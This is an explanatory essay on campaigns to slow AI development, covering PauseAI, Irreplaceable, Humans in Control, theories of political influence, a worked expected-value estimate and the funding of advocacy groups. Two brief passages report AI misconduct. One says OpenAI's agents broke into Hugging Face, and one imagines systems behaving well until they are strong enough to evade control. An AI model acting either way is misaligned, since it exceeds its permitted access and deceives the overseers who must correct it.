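# Building the influence of groups and ideas that favour slower AI development

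## The proposal and where it came from

Some people who want artificial intelligence to develop more slowly concentrate on strengthening the groups and ideas that favour slowing it, and leave particular laws and company policies to others or to a later date. They raise money, recruit members, seek press coverage and look for allies among politicians, hoping that the influence they gain will eventually slow AI development. The US advocacy organisation Irreplaceable works this way. Its *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting supporters and 2027 for building a coalition that includes labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations. During the 2028 elections, Irreplaceable intends to press every politician for a position on AI. It plans its main push for a federal law in 2029 and wants binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

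Slowing AI means any reduction in how fast people develop potentially dangerous AI. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) includes slower progress across the whole field, for example from a fall in funding; a shift of people and money away from riskier work; and a halt to whole categories of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Both a safety requirement that delays a company by six months and a permanent ban therefore count. A pause is a narrower measure that temporarily halts development of the most capable systems. Its advocates usually want governments to agree on it by treaty.

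### Why slow AI down, and why not

The fear behind most of this work is that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and lose control of it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes an estimate that campaigners often repeat. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The rationale in LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, a topic page on an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, is that delay would give researchers more time to make systems safe and governments more time to write rules. Other supporters worry about layoffs, electricity bills and children's safety, and Irreplaceable recruits on all of these issues under the slogan of "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown".

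Some opponents object because they think delay would deprive people of AI's benefits. Advanced AI might bring long and healthy lives, and Grace noticed that even a delay posterity would hardly notice could mean that people alive today die just before the benefits arrive. Investors and company founders also have money at stake, and they have spent some of it on politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. It had more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

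Some people share the fear of extinction but still think slowing down is a mistake. Grace collected their reasons, starting with three from the blogger Scott Alexander: slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, handing the lead to someone worse; coordinating the whole world looks very hard; and agitating against the people who build AI would lose safety researchers their friends inside the companies. Grace had also heard that any delay would only postpone the disaster by a few years, and that advanced AI would remove more existential risk than it adds. Another argument was that safety research goes best just before dangerous systems arrive, so slowing down early would achieve little.

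### Grace's essay and Stein-Perlman's sentence

In December 2022, Grace complained that people worried about extinction had mostly not weighed these arguments. In her experience, they had "dismissed and ignored" the option of actively slowing AI, although many accepted that one should avoid speeding it up. She saw a double standard, because the same community had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. It considered that goal wildly ambitious but worth attempting, yet thought it unrealistic to persuade people to hold off building one.

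She had several guesses about the reason. The phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage and terrorism, though it could equally mean lobbying companies to agree on when they would hold back a model. Opposing someone else's project felt hostile, unlike working on one's own. She also agreed with the pseudonymous writer lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, though she thought the first guess should be "probably", and she warned that she was describing a large community from one person's viewpoint. The dates on the LessWrong topic page suggest that people had already begun to break the silence. A post by lc on containing AI appeared in April 2022, and a post on "ways to buy time" followed in November. Readers gave lc's post 687 points and Grace's 558, the two highest scores on the page. Forum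 votes are weak evidence of anything beyond the forum, but these suggest that many readers had been waiting for somebody to raise the matter.

Grace listed options to show how ordinary slowing AI could look. Researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers could stop advancing AI, companies could decide in advance which situations would call for a pause, and regulators could limit the supply of computing power. Another option was to tell the world that AI was becoming seriously dangerous, so that broad condemnation would influence job choices, company policies and national laws. The means she suggested included science fiction, television appearances and opinion pieces. The last was to "help organize and empower the people who are already concerned", though she did not explain how.

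Four months later, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) stated the strategy in a single sentence in *Slowing AI*. He sorted the possible interventions into a long nested list. Some would help companies slow down for safety, for instance by agreeing on common standards. Others would cut companies' access to chips, data, outside research or skilled staff, or use policy to make AI harder to develop or sell. After the list, he mentioned some important actions that did not fit into it, such as not speeding AI up. The last was to cause "people/organizations/communities/memes" that will slow AI to gain "influence/resources/power".

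The slashes allow twelve combinations, from giving money to an organisation to giving influence to an idea. People, organisations and communities are all, loosely, groups or members of groups. A group can be a registered nonprofit with staff, a network of volunteers or an online following, so long as its members act together. A meme is an idea, phrase or image that spreads as people repeat it. "Freeze AI Now", the slogan of the walkout that Irreplaceable organised in October 2026, is an attempt at one. Memes can also work against slowing AI. The belief that technology follows an inevitable path, which Grace spent several pages disputing, spreads the same way, and people who hold it have little reason to join a campaign.

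Stein-Perlman did not develop the idea further. He called the whole post "underdeveloped" and said he was publishing it mainly to help with his own conversations. He left the general strategy off his list, but the list includes one version of it, because it quotes Grace's item in full, including the words about organising the people who are already concerned. He closed by writing that people in AI safety often seem to assume that government action requires persuading politicians, when technocrats "could largely suffice". If that is right, a movement of voters is an inefficient way to get what a few well-placed officials could deliver.

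The introduction to his series of posts, also titled *Slowing AI*, cautions that some ways of slowing AI will be bad, though others will be excellent. It adds that "slowing AI" is often a poor name for the real aim, which includes slowing the riskiest work in particular and lengthening the critical period just before dangerous systems arrive. These distinctions are hard to convey in a meme.

### Acting on AI and building the capacity to act

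People who try to influence AI directly choose a specific decision and try to get it made, such as a law restricting the training of large models, export controls on chips, or a company's decision to pause. Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced another direct attempt, a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that seeks to freeze the development of advanced systems at five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

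Building capacity is meant to influence policy later. Humans in Control, a US group that aims to win supporters in both parties, describes its current programme as mostly "base-building": finding volunteers, training some of them as leaders, forming chapters and giving talks. Its work on candidates will grow as the 2028 presidential campaigns develop, and its staff hope the winner will take executive action in early 2029. None of this changes what AI companies do in 2026. But if the politics or the technology changes, the organisers can use their trained people and local relationships to pursue a new target, whereas a bill drafted for one Congress may be no use to the next.

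Building influence takes time, and the delay could be a serious drawback. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that the window for slowing AI is probably short and that grassroots work takes a while to produce results. Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control, has good reason to want these claims to be compatible, but they are in tension. An organisation that reaches full strength in 2029 is of little help if the decisive AI systems arrive in 2027. Gates's answer is that donors should act within weeks rather than months.

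Those who accept the delay generally do so because they think direct efforts have too little political pressure behind them. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If so, politicians would be as indifferent to another well-argued bill as they were to the last, because there are too few people they expect to hear from again.

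A single project often serves both purposes. The October walkout made a demand of Congress and gathered names. A lawsuit brings publicity whatever the court decides, and a membership drive usually needs a concrete demand to attract members. The distinction still helps in judging results, because a campaign may double its membership even if its bill fails, or exhaust its volunteers winning a modest rule.

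### The main groups

Two of the organisations are older than the campaign for a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, and now argues publicly for stopping the development of superintelligence. In April 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong whose title ends "We Need to Shut it All Down". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale technological risks and funds others who do, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre has since helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations.

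PauseAI took its central demand from that letter. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 as a network of local groups, and it has mostly held small protests outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. (Transformer is a newsletter whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.) PauseAI US makes the same demand but is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, was leading it when Transformer profiled the groups in November 2025.

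Stop AI began in 2024 and practises civil disobedience. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, approaches lawmakers instead of holding demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's strategy, in which individual countries first adopt domestic rules against superintelligence and then build pressure for an international treaty.

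The two newest groups both started in 2026, Humans in Control in January and Irreplaceable in August. Humans in Control's long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Its director since August has been Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The October walkout reached 50 US cities and college campuses, though only about two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

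In December 2022, Grace was asking people who already feared AI to even consider slowing it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that companies must "slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and Irreplaceable promptly put the line on its walkout page. On 24 November, Grace posted a plan in *Memo* (Grace, 2026) for a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then recruit more members.

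## How influence is meant to slow AI development

Campaigners expect their work to affect AI companies in several steps. They use money and volunteers' time to organise supporters. Politicians see that support and conclude that acting on AI will do them less political harm than they feared, or may even win votes. They then pass a rule that slows the riskiest development, and the extra time lowers the chance of catastrophe. Any of these steps can fail, and the last can also have the opposite effect, because some ways of slowing AI would make it more dangerous.

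### The legislator without voters

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), ask readers to imagine a policy expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The member believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her constituents write to her about other things. In a second version, many constituents have spent six months telling her that they care about AI. She hears the same briefing, but now has enough public backing to act on it.

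Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the essay is partly an appeal to donors, so one would expect it to present PauseAI as what is missing. Its account has some support, though only from anecdotes. At the group's Brussels conference in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, commenting under the essay, recalled a politician's staffer claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI, at a time when surveys found that about four-fifths of people were concerned about its downsides. Asking for more public support can also be a polite refusal, and nobody has yet tested how Bricmont would vote if she had that support.

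Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, gives a second reason why politicians stay silent. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep the clients, while one who loses alone goes out of business. Similarly, politicians who warn about AI before their colleagues do take a risk alone, and a visible constituency lets them share it.

For a pause, which they want as a binding treaty, da Rui and Fournes list five conditions:

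1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that governments can put into effect;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden opening into political action.

PauseAI claims to supply the first, third and fifth, and mostly leaves elite agreement and the framework to experts and policy organisations. Its claim to the third looks weakest, because it has national groups in more than 15 countries but no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress, is under separate management. One commenter gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed, without evidence, that a treaty was about three times more likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers than with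 Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that a country on decent terms with both the US and China could offer a proposal that neither would see as surrender.

Fournes also says that demanding a pause is a means of organising a movement. A movement needs one clear demand, but its supporters could also back other safety policies, such as an international AI agency or agreed limits on what companies may build. If so, building the movement could be useful even without a treaty.

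### What politicians count

Da Rui and Fournes take their idea of a noticeable constituency from Charles Tilly, a historian of social movements. According to Wouters and Walgrave (2015), Tilly held that protest has more impact the more worthy, unified, numerous and committed the protesters appear. Worthy protesters look respectable and behave well, unified protesters share a message, and committed protesters are willing to give up time or comfort for the cause.

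This helps PauseAI answer the worry that many clumsy letters will persuade nobody. The expert makes the argument, and the letters show that voters cared enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI expects politicians to judge its support mainly by numbers, consistency and commitment, while experienced volunteers who meet them in person demonstrate its worthiness. Its protests are also meant to show how many supporters it has and how serious they are.

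Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Tilly's criteria by showing 269 Belgian elected officials invented reports of a protest about asylum. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, the crowd was either about 500 or more than 5,000, the banners carried one message or many, and the demonstrators either walked peacefully with their children or broke windows and scuffled with police. Numbers and unity affected the officials' opinions most. Worthiness had some effect on which side they took, and commitment had some effect on how important they thought the issue was. The effects were similar for officials on the left and the right.

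That is decent evidence for the link between organised people and politicians' attitudes, but the officials' existing views mattered much more than any feature of the protest. A good march might therefore encourage a legislator like Bricmont without changing an opponent's mind. The experiment also measured only opinions, while the chain of influence depends on votes. Leuschner (2024) found only a few studies of how politicians react to different types of protest. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, fewer than the small crowd in the experiment.

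### Four roles in a movement

PauseAI expects other groups to share this work, and it borrows a division of labour from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that a movement needs four kinds of participant. The "citizen" makes concern about the issue look normal. Da Rui and Fournes put science communicators in this group, along with eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The "reformer" works inside institutions, drafting and briefing, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. PauseAI sees itself as the "change agent", who organises ordinary people into a lasting force.

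The "rebel" forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes reserve this role for groups that draw on general anger at AI. They want to keep their distance from such groups, partly because they fear being associated with violence. They don't put PauseAI in this role, though many people would because it holds protests. Stop AI's blockades would also fit the role.

People can perform each role badly. In a chart by the Ulex Project (2021), a training organisation for activists, the ineffective reformer identifies more with officials than with the grassroots, and the ineffective rebel is ready to use any means, including violence. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Moyer developed the scheme by watching social movements over several decades. It is therefore a practitioner's rule of thumb, and da Rui and Fournes also call it that. It is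 useful for noticing that nobody is drafting the treaty, but a donor cannot use it to estimate how much a fourth change agent would add.

### Slowing AI without a law

Influence might also slow AI without legislation. Grace pointed out that people coordinate all the time without treaties. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it is bad for them. People who think Victorian clothes look better still don't wear them in the street, because nobody else does. Norms about acceptable speech can spread when people punish both offenders and those who fail to punish offenders, even if few believe in the original reason for the norm.

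Information, stigma and imitation could all slow AI development. If building a certain system would probably kill its builders, understanding the danger should deter most of them. Researchers who doubt the danger might still avoid work that their colleagues consider disgraceful. Governments could separately adopt similar rules because they have similar reasons to fear losing power to machines. Grace's best precedent is human cloning and genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued despite the possible competitive advantage. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

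To show how beliefs about danger change incentives, Grace used a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. With a 50% chance of destruction whenever anybody builds, your expected payoffs are:

| | The other player holds off | The other player builds |
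|---|---|---|
| You hold off | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is to copy the other player. If both hold off, neither has a reason to start.

The result depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding off only when *p* is below 45%. Building when the rival also builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats the −10 from holding off only when *p* is below 90%. So players who put the danger below 45% will build whatever the other does, and players who put it above 90% will never build. Between those thresholds, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A campaign that raised both players' estimates from 30% to 60% would make mutual restraint stable, provided each trusted the other to hold off.

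Grace acknowledges making up the payoffs. The real thresholds could be far from these, and many developers put the danger well below 45%. Another weakness of the comparison with sand is that a person who eats sand harms nobody else. A norm against building superintelligence would have to deter even the most optimistic well-funded developer, or be backed by law.

### Accidents and other sudden events

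Laws and norms can change unevenly. Da Rui and Fournes expect a single event to bring a surge of supporters and a short period in which politicians will consider options they had ruled out. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, call such a moment the "whirlwind". Da Rui and Fournes argue that only a movement that already exists can use it, which is their reason for building one before anyone knows what the event will be.

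The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 was roughly this kind of event. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone, and PBS reported that the release changed the discussion. President Trump then signed an executive order giving security officials a larger role in examining models before release. PauseAI sent its volunteers a rapid-response message about Mythos, and many of them said it helped them understand and explain the news. Da Rui and Fournes do not credit the message with any change in policy.

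In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. One is a worldwide ban on building systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. They think an accident might make a ban possible by convincing people of the danger and giving governments an obvious moment to agree. The accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on one correctable flaw. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or near miss into a ban.

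Their argument implies that preventing accidents can do hidden harm. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. They accept that preventing a particular accident may still be right. But they add that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to favour making companies pay for damage afterwards rather than licensing models in advance, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

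Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that doing so would bring about a ban. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and after a very large one it might be too late to regain control. The most dangerous systems might give no warning, behaving well until they were strong enough to misbehave without being stopped.

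Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that leveraging accidents means putting resources into the response after one happens, and that it does not support causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This answers the ethical objection to preparing for accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with their remark about licensing, where they find the alternative attractive because it prevents fewer accidents. The practical objections also remain, because a movement that waits for an accident of the right size may wait too long.

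Sterri and Skjelbred would use mass unemployment instead. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch, and unions could organise the people affected. They suggest that campaigners might support faster automation in the short run so that workers feel the shock at the same time. They acknowledge that the plan might fail if it became public. It could also produce an authoritarian backlash. Cappelen and colleagues reply that labour unrest has usually delayed machines but seldom stopped them for good, and that angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. Rapid automation would also make economies depend on AI, which would make a ban harder to impose.

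### Does public opinion have enough leverage?

In June 2026 the US government curbed two of the most advanced AI models without any visible pressure from voters. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut out every customer to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reported causes were a warning from Amazon's chief executive, worries about Chinese access and fears about cybersecurity (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, 2026).

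A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, used the episode to argue against da Rui and Fournes. The commenter reasoned that if a few officials can do this after a warning from one executive, people with contacts in the White House may have much more leverage than a movement. The commenter also thought that opinion surveys can already impress legislators and candidates, while administrators may care little about either surveys or crowds. Stein-Perlman similarly remarked that technocrats might be enough.

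Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but defended the narrower claim that even sympathetic politicians will not see a lasting, internationally binding pause through without pressure. Such a pause would go against both a rich industry and governments' desire to stay ahead. If an executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the decision just as quickly.

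Later events give Fournes some support. Within weeks the government had let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Fortune (2026) called the restrictions short-lived. But the order concerned access to finished models, so it is weak evidence of how long a limit on developing new ones would last, with or without voters behind it. Da Rui and Fournes also accept that restraint on human cloning came about without a strong constituency, but they argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. That is probably true, though it also means that a movement would have more to overcome.

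Some curbs on AI therefore don't need voters' support. The better argument for organising voters is that a long and expensive restriction will need defenders after the initial alarm has passed, though this is still a prediction.

### When slowing makes AI more dangerous

If the influence does slow development, four variables that Stein-Perlman named in 2023 help determine whether safety improves. He was concerned with "critical" systems, roughly those that could cause an existential catastrophe if their goals were wrong.

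One variable is the time before anybody deploys such a system. Another is the length of "crunch time", the period just before deployment, when researchers can study nearly dangerous models and the risks are easier to demonstrate. The others are how careful the leading developers are and how readily they coordinate instead of racing. A policy can improve one of these variables while making another worse.

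Stein-Perlman thought that a strong global treaty would be great, but that it would be bad for a careful leading company to slow down alone. The company would delay dangerous AI slightly and then lose its influence, and less careful companies would build the critical systems. He thought that a US moratorium imposed in 2023 would also do harm. A short moratorium would let more companies reach the front, and developers would make up some of the lost ground afterwards, when time was more valuable. A long one would let companies outside US jurisdiction take the lead. One critic replied that a US moratorium could become the precedent for a treaty, a possibility Stein-Perlman left out when he compared end states.

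Whether a slowdown is worth supporting can depend on its timing. Stein-Perlman favoured a joint slowdown by all the leading companies during crunch time but opposed one in 2023, because it would use up the lead that might let those companies slow down later. He did not think crunch time had begun, and expected to recognise it about a year ahead. Some readers thought it had already started, and one asked how anybody would know.

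Social pressure risks slowing the wrong developers. Stigma works best on people who care about their reputation, so it may drive conscientious researchers out of careful companies while leaving reckless companies untouched.

Falling behind can still be the right choice. In one of Grace's models, a rival puts everything into speed, while a careful developer can choose safety research but would then have no chance of finishing first. The rival gets half the value of that research. With the other numbers Grace chose, the careful developer should put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than the 50% chance of winning that the developer gives up. This could change if rivals ignored the research.

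### A worked example

A calculation can show how these uncertainties combine. All the numbers below are invented, and each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Money and time produce an organised constituency | 50% |
| The constituency changes politicians' incentives | 40% |
| Politicians pass a binding rule | 25% |
| The rule slows dangerous development | 50% |

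Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025, or a 2.5% chance that the campaign slows dangerous AI. Suppose that slowing has an 80% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by five, for example by letting reckless developers take the lead. On average, it lowers the risk by (0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 5) = 3 percentage points. The campaign's expected benefit is 2.5% of that, or 0.075 percentage points.

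The campaign may also provoke a backlash, perhaps by turning AI safety into a partisan cause. If a backlash has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk by half a percentage point, the expected harm is 0.05 points. That leaves a net benefit of 0.025 points, or one catastrophe averted per 4,000 such campaigns. The harm cancels much of the benefit because a backlash can happen whether or not a rule passes.

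Any one of the first four probabilities could fall by almost a third, for instance from 50% to 34%, and the result would still be positive. A backlash probability above 15% would make it negative. The result is most sensitive to the probability that slowing AI development lowers the risk. If that drops from 80% to just under 70%, with every other number unchanged, the campaign does more harm than good on average.

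If a sudden event raised the chance that the constituency changes politicians' incentives from 40% to 80%, and raised the chance of a binding rule to 50%, the net benefit would rise tenfold, to 0.25 points. This is why campaigners care so much about being ready for such an event. But if slowing AI development were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the same event would increase the damage, and so would every extra member and donation.

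## Raising money for the groups

For years, most philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It gave through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd put Good Ventures' share at more than half and wrote that it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Groups that Good Ventures turns down have few other large donors to ask.

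Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety needs more philanthropic funders, and it offers to help new donors find advisers and projects to co-fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor. Employees of AI companies have started giving too, most visibly in politics. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections, and an OpenAI researcher was among the donors.

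Grassroots groups also ask their own supporters for money. Humans in Control wants small recurring gifts to broaden its donor base and multi-year commitments to help pay its staff. PauseAI describes its French chapter as the first to sustain itself, with more than 100 paying members and staff on its own payroll. Dues probably don't cover that payroll, since 100 members paying €10 a month would bring in only €12,000 a year.

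### What the groups spend

Technical research attracts much larger sums. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The table compares that grant with the money of three political organisations.

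| Organisation | Main work | Sum | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Volunteer groups campaigning for a pause | Under $600,000 spent | 2023 to mid-2026 | da Rui and Fournes |
| Guardrails Alliance | Supporting AI regulation through elections | $11.7 million raised | Reported October 2026 | Curi |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | $36 million from one grant | Reported September 2026 | Stan |
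| Leading the Future and affiliates | Discouraging AI regulation through elections | $28.4 million spent | 2025 to October 2026 | Hashim and Irwin |

The figures mix spending, fundraising and a single grant, so only large differences between them are informative. Redwood's grant is more than 60 times what PauseAI had spent in total.

PauseAI's spending averages less than $200,000 a year. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes announced that its money would run out in October, and described what it would do with three different budgets. With $300,000 a year it could survive, keeping its executive team and holding two training conferences a year at their current size. About $1 million would also pay for directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organisers, and new chapters, particularly in Asia. With about $3.5 million, PauseAI would have five regional organisers, public affairs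 staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and its first paid publicity campaigns. Support for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

Even the survival budget is at least 50% higher than PauseAI's past average, probably because PauseAI has recently replaced a leadership group of about 20 people with a small paid team. Da Rui and Fournes also planned for a fundraising director, so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing".

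They argue that money limits PauseAI more than lack of interest does. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer, and across the federation they arrive faster than PauseAI can take them in. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Based on past spending, that would be at most about $2 million a year. PauseAI has never had a budget close to that, so the forecast is untested. Its costs have also been low in large part because of unpaid work, including two years of full-time volunteering by Fournes, and paid staff would cost more.

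PauseAI's October deadline has passed, and the press does not seem to have reported whether the group raised the money. One reader of the appeal had asked how PauseAI was explaining the deadline to its volunteers and what would happen to their projects. Local chapters mostly run themselves, so if the central team closed, they would probably lose shared software, training and international campaigns before they lost their own meetings.

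### Which donations can pay for election work

In the United States, a group's legal form determines whether it can campaign for candidates. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose any candidate and may lobby only to a limited extent. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, and it can campaign for candidates as long as this is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction.

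Humans in Control has both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity pays for public education, volunteer training, chapters and talks, while the 501(c)(4) pays for work on candidates that the charity cannot legally fund. An organiser paid by the charity can explain the dangers of AI at a meeting in an early primary state, but cannot tell the audience whom to vote for.

The tax rules make election work more expensive for donors. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $100,000 to a charity costs the donor $65,000. For the same cost, a 501(c)(4) would receive only $65,000, because the gift isn't deductible. Humans in Control says 501(c)(4) money is especially useful to it at the moment, but a donor who considers only the tax bill would make a deductible gift instead.

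A 501(c)(4) can also usually keep its donors' names private, while a super PAC has to disclose them. That privacy may reassure an AI researcher who wants to support a slowdown without telling an employer, but companies can use it too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without revealing their donors. It found that AI developers and a few key individuals had given more than $180 million to such groups and to super PACs before the 2026 midterms. The donors it names include Anthropic, which backs a group that supports safety candidates, so the total does not measure opposition to regulation.

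### The claim of underfunding

In November 2026, Gates wrote that grassroots groups had received far too little charitable and 501(c)(4) money compared with other parts of AI safety, and that this was not widely known. Gates also thought that poverty changes how organisations behave. A group that worries constantly about money may stop attempting ambitious projects, even ones it could carry out. Funders would then see a modest record and have less reason to give.

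Gates's article is mostly a round-up of grassroots groups, and the groups wrote most of the entries themselves. Nobody independently checked their claims. Gates compiled the article with an anonymous co-author, after working full-time in grassroots advocacy, and said many of the views in it were lightly held.

PauseAI's accounts are consistent with grassroots groups being "underfunded" in the sense that they receive much less than other groups. Gates also makes a stronger claim, that grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. Small budgets cannot establish this, because extra money might achieve little. Settling it would require comparing what an extra dollar achieves in organising with what it achieves in research or policy work.

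### Why funders hold back

The most direct explanation from a major funder is in *lukeprog's quick takes*, by a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). lukeprog wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. The examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical research. lukeprog added that public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

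This is a reasonable defence of the funder's past choices, but it applies less to grassroots organising. It concerns "splashy public communications", and a chapter that trains volunteers to visit their representative is doing something different. The comparison also favours whatever funders had already paid for, because behind-the-scenes work had years of large grants in which to produce results, while PauseAI had less than $600,000.

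The funder also said that it had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that some useful work did not suit its strengths. Critics suspect that the staff's backgrounds matter more. One critic estimates that academic-style thinkers outnumber political advocates by four to one on AI safety grantmaking teams. On this view, grantmakers favour research because they understand the proposals better and know the researchers personally, and without written scoring rules little corrects this bias. Such a bias would explain the pattern of grants, but so would an honest judgement that research is the better investment.

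Funders also worry that supporting a left-leaning group may alienate Republicans or help turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that they worry about this too much. Corporations routinely give to both parties, and few groups refuse money because the donor also supports the other side. The exception would be a donor as famous for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch. Coefficient Giving may be close to that exception. Curi reported that it has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic, and that Trump's allies had begun attacking both Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many of these donors come.

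Coefficient Giving also funds scientific and technological progress, and it has long believed that AI could bring enormous benefits. Funding research that makes AI safer is consistent with that programme, but funding a movement to halt the most advanced AI is harder to reconcile with it. Coefficient Giving has not, however, given this as its reason.

Other doubts concern the applicants. One reader of PauseAI's appeal thought it impossible to assess the organisation without knowing more about its history with PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes had said only that PauseAI US was separate, and da Rui replied that they would say more later. PauseAI had four months of money left, so donors could not easily wait for the answer.

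Funders may also attach unwritten conditions. One critic alleged that Open Philanthropy gave less to people who failed to notice its concerns about reputation, and that grantees could criticise OpenAI safely but took a slight risk if they criticised Anthropic. Another writer described a fund that cancelled a promised grant for political reasons it did not explain. Each account comes from one person and is unverified. The accounts are also hard to rule out because Open Philanthropy did not usually explain its refusals, which may itself lead applicants to guess at hidden rules.

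### Donors who own part of the industry

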